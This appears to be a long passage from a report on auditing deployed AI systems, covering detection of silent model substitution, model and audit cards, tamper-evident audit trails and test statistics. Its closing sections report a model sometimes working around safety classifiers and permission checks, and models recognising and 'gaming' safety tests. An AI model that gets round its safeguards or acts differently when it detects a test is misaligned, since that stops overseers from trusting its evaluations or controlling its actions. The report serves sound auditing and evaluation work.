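At xAI, the changes were in the prompt of its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025 someone added an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that users, who could read the prompt, pointed out the line and xAI removed it. In May, an unauthorised edit led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that this stopped within hours and that someone deleted many of the replies, which were evidence of the edit's effects. According to the news site IT-Online, xAI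 said that the edit had bypassed its code review and that it would publish its prompts on GitHub.

xAI's published prompts were incomplete when Grok began posting antisemitic remarks on X in July. xAI traced the remarks to a software update that brought back a set of old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, could link to dated public entries for the corrections xAI made later that month. But Willison also found that a sentence xAI blamed for the July posts appears nowhere in the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand. An auditor would have found the correct prompt for the days of the incident in a trace of the full text sent to the model, but not in the public copy.

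On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a name that appears to identify a fixed version, to an entirely different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected the switch from the responses and then found it in Together AI's public changelog. The old model's card did not record it. A customer's log would have shown the switch only if Together AI returned the new name and the customer saved it.

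### Comparing two sets of responses

An outside auditor typically sees only the interface that ordinary users see, after the fact and without internal logs, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) observes. The auditor can still compare responses. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a standard statistical problem. Let $P$ be the distribution of responses from a reference, such as the published weights of an open model or the same service at an earlier date, and let $Q$ be the distribution from the service under test. The null hypothesis, which stands unless the data make it implausible, is

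$$H_0:\ P = Q$$

The test then takes four steps.

1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect about ten responses to each from both sources, which makes 250 per source.
2. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token (or the same character). Call this count $k$.
3. Compare the average match within each source with the average match between them:

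$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

4. Pool all 500 responses, deal them at random into two sets, and compute $D$ again. Repeat this many times. If the real $D$ is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, reject the null hypothesis.

Suppose two responses from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, and two from different sources agree at 9. Then $D = 12 + 12 - 18 = 6$. If both sources served the same model, all three averages would be about equal and $D$ would be close to zero.

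Because of the 95% cut-off, the test wrongly reports a difference in about 5% of cases where there is none. That is tolerable for a single test, but a firm that ran one every week would get two or three false alarms a year. The test can also miss a real change. In simulations with models that a provider had compressed or watermarked, it had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically missed such changes almost a quarter of the time. It caught every swap of one model for another except within Meta's Llama family, where power fell to about 75%.

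Gao and colleagues then tried the test on 31 Llama endpoints (an endpoint is a model as one provider serves it) in the summer of 2024. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% and passed an endpoint if it matched Meta's published weights at either of two numerical precisions. Even so, 11 endpoints failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

The hiring firm would have trouble using this method in November. It can easily collect responses from the current service, but it has reference responses for 1 March only if someone saved them. The bias auditor's 2,000 scores can't serve as the reference, because the test needs repeated responses to the same prompt and the auditor ran each version of each CV once. The firm would also have to restore the January prompt and the March memory for the comparison. Otherwise, the test would merely detect the firm's own edit of 10 June.

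### Cheaper tests and continuous tracking

*DiFR* (2025) summarises a 2025 method by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one response per prompt from the service. The auditor generates about 100 more responses from a local copy of the reference model and ranks the service's response among them by probability. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread across prompts. The method requires the reference model's probabilities, so in practice it suits open-weight models.

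Before a language model outputs a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest few. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and track these log probabilities over time. The values vary a little even between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches, so the method compares averages. It could detect a single step of further training. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

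The researchers tracked 189 endpoints this way for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of the 37 affected open-weight models, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The pinned gpt-4o-2024-08-06 showed no change between June and December, while Microsoft's Azure service had one change on an endpoint named simply gpt-4o. These counts are probably conservative, because the researchers flagged only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation. They could not confirm most of the suspected changes. Two of the providers they asked declined to give details, and two did not reply. The method works only on endpoints that return probabilities, which were 23% of those the researchers could contact through the gateway OpenRouter.

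The 2026 method that detected the Together AI switch needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts whose two most probable next tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, an unchanged model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, but even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, so the model returns only one of them. If the two tokens are equally likely, three requests to an unchanged model will all return the same token with probability $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 25\%$, far too high a false-alarm rate for one prompt. The chance of this happening on five independent prompts is $0.25^5$, or about 0.1%. Chauvin and colleagues used five prompts and three requests per prompt. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. If M-1 had suitable prompts, as about three quarters of endpoints did, the hiring firm could have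 dated the provider's change in May to within a few days with such a check.

### Honest changes and partial ones

A provider may have good reasons to change how it serves a model, and a test can wrongly report such a change as a switch to a different model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (*AgentProv*, 2026) try to avoid this error by comparing which tool a model picks when several would do the job equally well. When a provider added its own system prompt, their test wrongly reported a different model in 7% of cases, compared with 67% for the test by Gao and colleagues and 53% for the rank-based test.

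This result did not hold everywhere. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested six methods, including AgentProv, on a coding service that ran the model it claimed, in nine legitimate configurations. Every method falsely accused the service in at least one configuration. Three, including the one by Gao and colleagues, rejected the service every time it ran with the model's reasoning switched off. When Lu and colleagues compared services against one default configuration, using four batches of tasks instead of one raised the average false alarm rate from 23.7% to 37.0%. This makes sense because the configurations do differ, and a larger sample is better at detecting a difference.

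Their solution is to make the provider's permitted configurations part of the claim, and to reject the claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. For the same model, this cut false alarms from 68.6% to 1.4%. The inventory in effect becomes part of the null hypothesis, which gives a firm another reason to get an inventory from its provider.

Allowing for more configurations makes real substitutions harder to catch, especially partial ones. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, considers a provider that secretly sends one request in ten to a cheaper model. With 200 requests and an allowance for legitimate configurations, the tests by Gao and by Zhu never detected the substitution. The paper's own method, which looks for individual responses that are improbable under the claimed model, detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In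 one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the method failed completely even with 400 requests.

Faults can be rarer than that. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a test of 250 requests would have included about two affected ones on average. The routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so a test might well have included no affected requests even though some customers had many.

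### From a detected change to the audited claim

If the test rejects the null hypothesis, the auditor learns only that the responses differ. The cause could be new weights, an edited prompt or different chips, and Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish between these causes. Hardware attestation, in which a server's chips certify the software they run, could identify the system more directly, but only with the provider's cooperation.

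The size of a difference is also a poor guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with accuracy on programming problems and found only a moderate correlation ($R^2$ = 0.392). Some endpoints produced very different text but solved about the same share of problems. For the hiring firm, $D$ could be large even if the bias ratio hadn't changed. It could also be small when the ratio had dropped below 0.80, if the change mainly affected the scores of women with career gaps.

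A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that the systems are the same, since the sample may have been too small. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the two sources differ by at least some margin, and the auditor needs enough data to reject that assumption. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops such tests with the same family of distance measures. But someone has to choose the margin, and there is no obvious way to convert a number of matching tokens into a ratio of selection rates.

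The firm would do better to use a quick daily check to decide when to rerun the test on the 1,000 pairs of CVs. If the check had flagged M-1 in May, the firm could have rerun the test that week and found out whether the ratio was still above 0.80.

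## Checking model documentation against the system in use

Once an auditor has worked out which system was running, they can compare it with its documentation. In the hiring example, this includes the provider's model card for M-1, any technical file the law requires, and any notes the firm kept about its own prompt and memory. The card is the easiest to get, but it covers only the model.

### What the documents contain

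*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the model card, a document that describes a model's intended uses, limits, training data and test data, and gives its test results both overall and for different groups of people. The paper's two examples were a model that detected smiles in photographs and one that scored online comments for toxicity. Each model did one narrow job, so a short card could hold most of what a user needed to know.

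General-purpose models need longer documentation. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what AI companies disclose after release, puts Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 at more than two hundred pages. System cards cover dangerous capabilities, misuse and safeguards as well as ordinary performance. Despite the name, they usually describe only the developer's own product, not anything that customers build on top of it.

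A legal technical file, such as the one the EU AI Act requires for a high-risk system, should cover the whole product, including its purpose, data and human oversight. Companies write it for the authorities and don't have to publish it, so an outside auditor may need the company's permission to read it.

### Which statements an auditor can check

An auditor can check some statements in these documents with an ordinary user account, but needs the company's own records to check others. A few are worded in a way that no evidence could confirm or refute. Anthropic's cards from 2026 contain examples of all three.

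Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 70.6% on MMMU-Pro, a public benchmark of questions about images. An outsider can run the same questions on the same model if the prompt and settings are known and the provider still offers that model. A model's answers vary between runs, so a result one point lower would mean little, but a result ten points lower would need an explanation. The auditor should read the contract first, because Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six out of nine providers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broader bans on using the service to compete.

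Anthropic writes in the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the two models "meet or exceed the cybersecurity performance of Claude Mythos 5" across its internal evaluation suite. To check this, an auditor would need the tasks, the records of each run, and the time and number of attempts each model had. It is unclear from the sentence whether the new models did at least as well on every test or only overall, but the records would show this.

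An auditor with access should also ask which version of the model produced each result. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic states that it tested the final released version of Opus 4.7, but some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Using the highest result is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it is a poor guide to how the version a customer uses will behave.

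The September card also states that Anthropic now assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". An auditor can confirm the change from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which in July rated the alignment risk from an earlier model, Fable 5, as very low. But it's hard to see what could prove the new rating wrong, since anyone would expect a year without a catastrophe under either rating. With access, an auditor could check a related claim, such as whether Anthropic's staff reviewed the incidents the company cites as its reason for the change.

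The auditor also has to record which edition of a card they read. On 10 February, Anthropic corrected the MMMU-Pro score from 70.7% to 70.6%. The same day, it added the word "frontier" to its description of an earlier promise about "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, to match the promise's original wording. The score change is trivial, but adding "frontier" could affect whether the promise covers a particular model. Anthropic listed both changes at the front of the card, so readers can find them.

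### How complete and current the documents are

Many model cards omit the information an auditor most needs. A 2024 study by Liang and colleagues covered 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), the study found notable gaps in how cards describe limitations and evaluation. Other work reviewed in the paper found that models often perform differently in independent use than their providers claimed.

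The largest developers do better on some points. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information about their flagship models of May 2025. The average was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, but the two figures are hard to compare because only nine of the 100 items stayed the same. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Scores rose by almost ten points on average after companies saw their first results and responded, so the index partly measures how much effort a company put into answering.

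For an auditor, the individual items are more useful than the total:

- Twelve of the 13 companies published results on capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests.
- Four tested for risks before release and published the results at release.
- None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a high score might partly reflect memorised answers.
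- All 13 kept a changelog, but six had no published protocol for naming and retiring versions.

Agents have less documentation. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56%. The share was highest, at 66%, for agents that businesses use to automate their work. Only four of the 30 had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. An empty entry doesn't prove that the company did no testing, since it may have kept the results private.

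Even complete test results are of limited use if nobody can tell which version they describe. Of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied, seven published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic identified the version it had tested by a pinned name, and they gave it partial credit because not every result came from that version. No provider gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model it serves is the one it tested. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers request dated names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't link these two sets of names. One researcher did all the scoring for the study, though a co-author later checked the evidence.

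It is less clear how often developers change a model without updating its card. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) asserts that major updates rarely lead to new documentation. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, calls the result "code–document drift" and gives the plausible explanation that people write the documents by hand after the work is finished, and then the data, code or settings change. Abraham and Bucknall propose comparing the number of changes to a deployed model with the number its provider documents, but this would take continuous monitoring, which their study didn't attempt. They found that providers' changelogs cover launches and prices more reliably than changes in how existing models behave. Facchini likewise found that providers give dates for product drift but not for version drift, which would leave the hiring firm's May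 change undated.

Companies can keep a system card current if they choose to. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Two days later, it revised the description of the safeguards on frontier language-model development, because it had replaced the initial safeguards with a version that makes the system fall back to an Opus model. It also removed a footnote about how the model behaved under the initial safeguards. An auditor still relying on a copy saved on 10 June would have checked for the wrong safeguard.

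### The model on the card and the system in use

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of one model, so a result for one may not hold for the other, even within a single card. Companies that host other developers' models add further differences. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure service by default applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not apply.

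The customer then adds a prompt, tools and often a memory. In the notation used earlier, a card reports on

$$f(x;\ \theta,\ c_0,\ s_0,\ r)$$

where $c_0$ is the developer's test configuration and $s_0$ is whatever the system had stored at the time, often nothing. The customer runs

$$f(x;\ \theta,\ c_1,\ s_1,\ r)$$

The weights $\theta$ may be identical, but the outputs can still differ.

The fictional card for M-1 reports 91% agreement with human graders on English-language CVs. Suppose the provider measured this with a plain prompt, no tools and no memory. By 20 August the hiring firm was using its own prompt, filter, tools and memory of recruiters' comments. The provider had never seen any of these, so its card couldn't cover their effect on scores.

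Even if the 91% is accurate, it measures how often M-1 agrees with the graders, not whether M-1 is biased, so an auditor would be wrong to accept it as evidence of fairness. Suppose the graders assess 100 men and 100 women and advance 50 of each. M-1 agrees with them on 182 of the 200 CVs, which is 91%. If all 18 disagreements are women whom the graders advanced and M-1 rejected, M-1 advances 50 men and only 32 women. The ratio is 32/50, or 0.64, well below the criterion of 0.80. The disagreements could also cancel out, and an auditor can't tell from the card whether they do.

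In many businesses, nobody can describe the whole system. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which companies build agents by filling in templates. The platform automatically chooses which OpenAI model to use. HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will do with their agents, and the customers can't inspect the model. HubSpot's public safety material is mostly security certificates and a mention of penetration testing that omits the method and results, so customers can use little of it to judge an agent's behaviour.

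The hiring firm is in a similar position, but it could use its inventory to write a card for the combined system and attach the provider's card for M-1. The most useful entry would be a bias result for the combined system, with the test date and the configuration the auditor tested.

### Why the documents are still worth having

A written claim gives an auditor something to test. M-1's provider reported 91% agreement, so if a customer measured 70% under the stated conditions, that would be evidence that the claim was wrong or that the model had changed since. Without the published figure, the same result would show only that the model performed poorly. Developers can also correct published claims. Abraham and Bucknall mention that xAI used its card for Grok 4.1 to correct an error in earlier reporting.

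Model documentation also records how the provider intended the model to be used. The firm's trace shows that a recruiter approved the rejection 13 minutes after M-1 scored the application, but it doesn't show that the provider had warned in the model card against using M-1 for employment decisions without human review. With both records, the regulator can ask whether the recruiter properly reviewed the application in those 13 minutes or just clicked to approve the rejection.

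A warning can also help settle who is responsible. The provider warned in M-1's card that scores may shift with the wording of the prompt, so the firm would struggle to blame it for the effects of the firm's own prompt edit on 10 June. The provider cannot use that defence for May, when it changed the service itself.

Companies may use documents mainly to shift responsibility. The AI Agent Index found that platforms for building agents often leave safeguards to the customer and document few of their own. A warning is fair when the customer can act on it. The hiring firm could have tested its new prompt, but it couldn't have tested for a change in May that it didn't know about.

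### Documents linked to versions

One fix is to tie each document to an exact version of the model. Abraham and Bucknall report that the hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can write down the hash and later request the same version. Abraham and Bucknall see this as proof that linking documents to versions is technically possible. A hash of the model wouldn't cover the hiring firm's prompt or memory, though, so the firm would still need its own inventory.

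Other proposals focus on documenting changes when they happen. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes DocML, a tool that links documentation to code and prompts developers to fill it in as they work. Abraham and Bucknall would require providers to disclose, within a fixed period, any change to components such as system prompts, filters, routing or tools. They would call for new documentation or a full re-evaluation after larger shifts in behaviour or capability. Under such a rule, the hiring firm might have learned about the May change, depending on what the provider altered, but not about its effect on the bias ratio.

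### Audit cards

Test reports also have gaps. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) read 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on evaluations of frontier systems by developers and outside bodies. Seven specified what access and resources the evaluators had. Only three covered the selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts, and these details mostly concerned the people who provided human scores for comparison. None listed conditions that would make its findings obsolete. The researchers graded only what the reports disclosed, so a poorly described evaluation may still have been done well.

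They propose an audit card with six headings, and ask evaluators to state their assumptions, justifications and limitations throughout. For the hiring firm's audit, it might look like this:

| Heading | Entry for the test of 1 March |
|---|---|
| Who | Two statisticians who have tested other hiring tools |
| What | Selection rates by sex for the whole system: M-1, prompt of 20 January, 212 comments in memory. Result lapses if the prompt changes or the memory passes 300 comments |
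| How | 1,000 CVs, each scored once under a man's name and once under a woman's. Ratio 0.92; minimum 0.80 |
| Access | The firm's test account and prompt. No information from M-1's provider about its servers |
| Integrity | The firm chose and paid the auditors |
| Review | No outside review. The auditors accept corrections by email |

With this card, the regulator could see in November that the result had lapsed by 10 June at the latest. The card wouldn't reveal the May change, but it would show that the auditors had no information about the provider's servers and couldn't vouch for them.

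The card doesn't prove that its entries are true. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that disclosures are hard to verify and that thorough reporting takes time, which small auditors may not have. Some companies will want to withhold details, and the authors suggest redacting those rather than leaving the whole card unpublished. A visible redaction is better for readers than leaving the details out without saying so, because they can see what to ask about.

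### A running record of who approved what

Audit cards describe one evaluation, whereas Ojewale and colleagues want to document everything that happens between evaluations, including decisions. In their audit trail, software records technical events, such as a new prompt or a completed test, and staff add three kinds of entry by hand. An approval authorises a change. A risk waiver allows an exception to the usual controls, under stated conditions or for a limited time. An attestation is a signed-off statement, for example that an evaluation is complete. Each entry has a named owner, a reason and a reference to the version it covers.

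If the hiring firm had kept such a trail, part of it might read:

```
10 June 09:02 | prompt changed: edition of 20 January -> edition of 10 June
10 June 09:15 | RISK WAIVER: go live before bias test; test due by 30 June
              | owner: head of recruitment | reason: backlog of applications
10 June 09:20 | APPROVAL: deploy edition of 10 June | owner: IT manager
20 Aug  17:00 | (no bias test recorded since 1 March)
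```

The last line is the auditor's note, since a trail has no entries for things that nobody did. Unlike an output log, the trail in this version of events shows that the firm knew it should test the new prompt, gave itself 20 days to do so, and had not recorded a test by the time it rejected the applicant.

To make the trail tamper-evident, the software computes a hash for each entry from the entry's own content and the hash before it:

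$$h_i = H(e_i,\ h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the entry and $H$ is a standard hash function, SHA-256 in the researchers' prototype. If someone later changes the deadline in the waiver from 30 June to 30 September, the waiver's hash no longer matches its content. An auditor finds the mismatch by recomputing the hashes in order. But a person who controls the whole file could recompute the waiver's hash and every later one, or delete the most recent entries and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. Ojewale and colleagues therefore suggest adding digital signatures and registering evidence of the chain with an outside timestamping service.

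The prototype works with common software for training and serving models, and needs few changes to existing code. The paper leaves to future research whether organisations would use such a trail well or behave differently because of it. A careless firm could give the same one-line reason for approving every change, and the hashes in its trail would still be valid.

The trail also cannot show that one event caused another. In the bank-chatbot scenario, investigators would still have to analyse logs and interview staff to learn why the customer got unsuitable advice. At the hiring firm, the trail would show that the prompt was edited before the rejection, but not that the edit lowered the score.

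Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies could cover changes made by a provider, such as the one in May, by sharing signed references to their entries. These references would include a version identifier and a hash but leave out the confidential content.

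## What a test shows about the system on the day it is run

In the hiring example, the auditors tested the system the firm was using on 1 March, before any of the changes. It advanced CVs under women's names at 0.92 times the rate for men's names. How much this shows, even about that day, depends on how many CVs the auditors used, how well those CVs represented real applications, and what the ratio measures.

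### Sampling error

Suppose the auditors had instead counted the system's decisions on real applicants in February and found that it advanced 120 of 400 men (30%) and 96 of 400 women (24%). The ratio is 0.24/0.30, or 0.80, which just meets the criterion. But the same system would have produced a somewhat different ratio with another 800 applicants.

The usual way to estimate this uncertainty is to take the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of

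$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{96}-\frac{1}{400}+\frac{1}{120}-\frac{1}{400}} \approx 0.117$$

Dividing and multiplying 0.80 by $e^{1.96 \times 0.117}$, or about 1.26, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.64 to 1.01. The data are therefore compatible with a system that advances men and women at equal rates, and with one that advances women at less than two thirds of the rate for men. Four times as many applicants, at the same rates, would narrow the interval to about 0.71 to 0.90, which would rule out equal rates but leave open whether the system meets the criterion.

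The March test had a better design because the auditors submitted each CV under both a man's and a woman's name. Suppose the system advanced 440 CVs under both names, 60 only under the man's name and 20 only under the woman's. Only the 80 CVs with different outcomes add to the uncertainty, so the standard error is $\sqrt{80/(500 \times 460)}$, or about 0.019, and the interval is 0.89 to 0.95. With different CVs for men and women, the interval would have been 0.84 to 1.01. The paired test supports the claim that the system met the four-fifths criterion on CVs like these, but it also shows that a woman's name lowered an applicant's chances.

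Claims about rare failures need far more data. Suppose the firm claims that its system never invents a qualification when it explains a score, and an auditor checks 300 explanations and finds no inventions. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

If a system fails each trial independently with probability $p$, the chance that it gets through 300 trials without a failure is $(1-p)^{300}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 1%. A test with no failures in 300 trials therefore leaves open a failure rate of up to about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. As a rule of thumb, $n$ trials without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about $3/n$, so an auditor would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to lower that limit to one in 100,000.

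Some important failures are too rare for a test of a few hundred trials to catch reliably. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, it found that the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. These and some even rarer problems occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. A test of 300 trials has only about a 3% chance of including a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time.

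### Coverage and the choice of measure

A confidence interval accounts for chance in drawing the sample, but not for drawing it from the wrong population. If all 1,000 CVs in the March test came from graduates, the interval of 0.89 to 0.95 wouldn't apply to the firm's warehouse applicants. Owotogbe and colleagues similarly point out that testing an image classifier on noisy images doesn't establish how it handles fog.

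Even with a representative sample, an average score can hide poor performance in some categories. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) examines a language-model pipeline that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing problems and drug use, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. If the criterion is 83%, the pipeline passes overall but fails in 11 categories. Agreement was lowest for identifying high-priority patients, where a hospital would probably least want errors.

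Tests of what a model can do may also be too easy. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, the independent evaluator METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this conclusion partly on trends from earlier models and some information from Anthropic.

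The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of cases. In the February figures, the system rejected 70% of men and 76% of women. The ratio of rejection rates is 0.92, which looks much better than the 0.80 ratio of acceptance rates, although the decisions are the same. Vadlamani and colleagues note that AVOIR, a fairness-auditing tool, confirmed each side's claims in the COMPAS dispute on that side's own measure. They add that fairness has some numerical rules, such as the four-fifths rule, while people often have no definition of safety beyond recognising unsafe behaviour when they see it.

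The name-swapping test cannot detect bias that comes from details other than the name. The system's memory included a recruiter's comment that long career gaps rarely work out. If more women than men have such gaps, this comment could lower women's selection rate. But in the March test each CV had the same gap under both names, so the comment would have affected both versions alike. A count of real decisions could show a difference in selection rates, but it would also reflect any differences in qualifications between the men and women who applied. An auditor who has the resources for both measures should use both.

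### Choosing cases during the test

Auditors often choose test cases as they go. For example, they might try a few, notice that the system struggles with career changers, and then try more of those. This is a sensible way to find faults, especially when an expert has to check every answer and has time for only 10 to 50. But ordinary statistical tests assume that the auditor decided beforehand how to choose cases and how many to test. An auditor who recalculates a standard significance test after each case, and stops as soon as the result looks significant, will eventually find a "fault" even in a system that has none.

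Zhou and colleagues offer a method that allows this flexibility. They define a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a share $\epsilon$ of all cases and on which the system's average score falls below a threshold $q$. The claim under test is that no such subgroup exists:

$$H_0:\ V(S) \ge q \quad \text{for every subgroup } S \text{ with a share of at least } \epsilon$$

Here $V(S)$ is the average score in the subgroup. The auditor then bets against the claim.

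Suppose the hiring system must agree with human graders on at least 90% of CVs in every group that makes up 5% or more of applications. The auditor suspects that agreement is only 70% in some group and starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Before seeing each result, the auditor picks a group and draws a CV from it.

- If the system disagrees with the graders, the auditor multiplies the stake by 0.30/0.10, or 3.
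- If it agrees, the auditor multiplies the stake by 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78.

When the true rate of agreement is exactly 90%, this is a fair bet, because $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 0.78$ is about 1. When agreement is higher, the auditor loses on average. So if the claim is true, no way of picking groups can make the stake grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The auditor can therefore reject the claim at 20 with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, no matter when the test stops. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. Three disagreements in a row would take the stake to 27, which is enough to reject the claim. Four disagreements and five agreements would also be enough, taking it to about 23.

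The paper's most powerful version estimates the failure rate as results come in, instead of fixing it at, say, 70%. It also spreads the stake over different starting points, because an auditor may need time to find the weakness.

Passing the audit requires a second bet, against the claim that the auditor's strategy will have homed in on a failure mode by case $m$, a budget set in advance. Rejecting that claim means that the system passed this particular audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reject the claim before case $m$ with more power than its false-alarm rate. They also prove that, as the budget grows, a pass shows that the whole system is free of failure modes only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any that existed.

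The first experiment tested the method on 448 science questions, with simulated answers from a system that was weak in chemistry. The threshold was 85%, and each of the 100 runs could use up to 250 answers. Strategies that adapted to earlier results detected the weakness much more often than strategies fixed in advance, which frequently passed the faulty system. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with about 15 to 25 answers. In a second experiment, on the clinical notes, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were.

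These results are encouraging for auditors who can check only a few dozen cases. But four failures in nine cases would not mean that the system fails 44% of the time, because the auditor was looking for hard cases. If the auditor invents the cases instead of drawing them from real use, the group that fails may make up less than 5% of real applications. The auditor in these experiments was a program, and the paper leaves human auditors to future work.

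### Test conditions and ordinary use

Even well-chosen cases may not reproduce the conditions of use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and let some of its staff use. During that use, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It suspended access and used the failures to build new tests.

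Test conditions can also leave out part of the product. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so the results may overstate the product's risk. In another test, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards planned influence campaigns against simulated targets. It scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets weren't people.

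When testers include the safeguards, they have to decide how to count them. Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in one index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which included the older model's answers in the score. Another company, Vals AI, published one score that included these answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The first score is more useful for auditing the service customers receive, and the second for auditing Fable 5 itself.

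The March test measured which CVs the system advanced but left out the firm's recruiters. A recruiter approves each rejection and could correct a biased score or add a bias of their own. The auditors could have checked for either effect by comparing the system's scores with the recruiters' final decisions.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution while the tests ran. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the scandal as an example of how companies can engineer products to pass tests. A language model may come to recognise tests without anyone programming it to, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI found that its o3 and newer models reasoned more about their situation during training meant to improve their capabilities.

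Hobbhahn, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes a rise from about 2% to 20.6% in how often models showed awareness of being tested, starting with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (June 2026) that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of each of six models could tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance, though different wording in the two sets of prompts might explain part of this.

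Anthropic publishes rates for its recent models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that an investigator examines the model's internal activity in each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that recognising a test appeared to influence a concrete choice. The share of transcripts that reached this score was:

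| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These rates apply to the scenarios in Anthropic's audit, so they don't predict how often a model would recognise a bias test on ordinary CVs. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the clearest cases came mainly from extreme scenarios, such as telling the model that a misaligned AI had stolen it, or from scenarios meant to look like tests. The effect of awareness on the model's behaviour matters more to an auditor than the rate, and cheema also objects that the latest card gives little indication of that effect's direction or size.

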